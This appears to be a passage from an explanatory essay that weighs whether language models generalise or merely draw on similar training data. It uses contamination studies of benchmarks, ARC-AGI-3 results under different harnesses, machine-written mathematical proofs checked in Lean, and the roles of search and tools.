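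The contrast fits other researchers' findings about facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models recall facts better, and encode them in a simpler form, when the names involved occur often in the training text. A model could calculate a slope from a formula, which it can't do for someone's birthplace.

Ruis and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that models solve mathematics problems by retrieving stored answers. It's less clear that the result counts against Cunningham, who requires only "sufficiently similar tasks", because a worked example with different numbers might qualify. But a model that can find any slope after reading how to find one has learned a method from the example. The estimates are also approximate, the documents were a small sample of the training text, and the questions were much easier than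 those current models can answer.

### Test questions in the training text

A high score on a public test may mean little if the model has trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. Companies often keep their training text secret, so researchers look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to programming problems, of a kind a person would ignore, and measured how suddenly a model's performance dropped. Such changes should harm performance if the model has memorised the problem, but not if it understands it. The test covered eight open models and 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity to the changes reached 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, which was part of the model's training data.

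Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs that many researchers suspected of contamination, had scores of only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, the scores were below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be generalising on these benchmarks. But a low score can also mean that a model does badly with or without the changes, and so has little performance to lose. A model that hasn't memorised a problem can still get a high score if it never understood the problem well.

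Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. For 13.8 per cent of them, they found close matches that included the correct answer. When questions were reworded to describe their subject indirectly instead of naming it, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost almost 15 points, but GPT-4o lost none.

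This test used only about 100 questions. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, so some may have been harder or less clear, and the wording may have been easier for GPT-4o than for the other models. Even if memorised wording caused the whole drop in accuracy, the models kept most of their accuracy, so contamination can inflate scores without accounting for most of the accuracy. But a model would also keep its accuracy if it had seen the same facts in other words, and MMLU mostly tests facts.

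### Games without instructions

Researchers can avoid the problem by using tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The organisers keep the test games off the internet, so a model can't have memorised them from a public source.

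When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Pleiss and colleagues cited it as evidence of a persistent weakness, because the best models scored below 1 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score at release of 0.50 per cent in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. It later reported scores of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores.

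Both scores came from the same model weights, so the gap between them helps explain why the model failed. If Astra had failed on the standard harness because its training lacked similar games, better management of its working notes shouldn't have helped. Most of Astra's remaining failures were therefore probably not due to missing training cases, though someone who saw only the lower score could easily have thought they were.

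The rise from March to September is harder to interpret. Developers could have built thousands of games similar to the public samples and trained their models on them. The test games would then be new variations on a familiar type. On the coverage view, that explains the whole improvement. On the opposing view, a model that trains on some games and then works out the rules of others has learned how to explore, which is the skill the test was meant to measure. Deciding between these views would require knowing what the developers trained on, or testing the same models on games of a quite different design.

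### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an open mathematical problem is a stronger safeguard against stored answers, because no document contains the solution. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

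A Lean proof that passes the check is correct for the statement as written in Lean, so mathematicians only need to confirm that this is the statement they care about. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts alone also don't give a success rate, because that depends on how many problems the model attempted. RetroChessBench has the opposite bias, since Pricope picked puzzles that Astra had failed.

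If even some of these results hold up, stored answers can't explain them. A defender of coverage can still say that the model combined known techniques in known ways. But many proofs published by people do the same, and a new proof may need hundreds of steps in an order that no earlier proof used. If "lookup" includes this much combining, the word no longer excludes much.

The contrast with the chess puzzles gives the coverage view better support. Mathematical text is full of worked proofs, and programs can check an unlimited number of new ones during training, whereas backward chess has few explained solutions. The two results come from different models, though, and OpenAI describes the one that wrote the manuscripts as more capable than Astra. A fair comparison would give one model both kinds of problem, with the same time to work on each.

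### Practice, search and tools

People who favour the coverage view usually explain recent progress by more training on similar tasks, longer searches and the use of tools. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan (2025) compares models to the old astronomy that described planets as moving on circles upon circles. Each added circle improved the predictions without revealing the law of gravity. He trained small transformers on simple grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule, and reports that they had trouble finding the rule. He thinks reasoning partly helps, because a model can search through possible programs and correct itself, but only with methods it also learned from data.

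People also need practice, so a model's need for it doesn't by itself favour either view. Cunningham claims that models need more practice than people do and transfer less from it. Huang and colleagues' inserted tasks show that practice can teach a model a rule that works on held-out cases, so the amount of practice alone isn't enough to tell which kind of learning took place.

Search differs from lookup if the model can recognise a good answer. In a backward chess puzzle, a program can check whether a game is legal and ends in the right position. A model that proposes thousands of games and checks each one can find a solution that resembles nothing in its training text. There are far too many possible games to try them all, so the model still needs good proposals, and those may depend on familiar patterns.

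When a language model uses tools, some of the generalising happens outside the network. For example, a model can multiply two ten-digit numbers by writing a line of Python. It needs to know how to write that line, and such lines are extremely common in its training text. Python then multiplies any numbers correctly, so the system as a whole follows an exact rule, but its success doesn't show whether the network could multiply the numbers itself.

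A direct test of Cunningham's comparison would need people as well as models. Researchers could invent several versions of chess and check that they were equally hard for players who had learned each one from the start. They could then explain the new rules to people and models and give both the same number of practice games. If models lost much more skill than people when the rules changed, even with time to reason, rarity would matter more for models, as Cunningham predicts.
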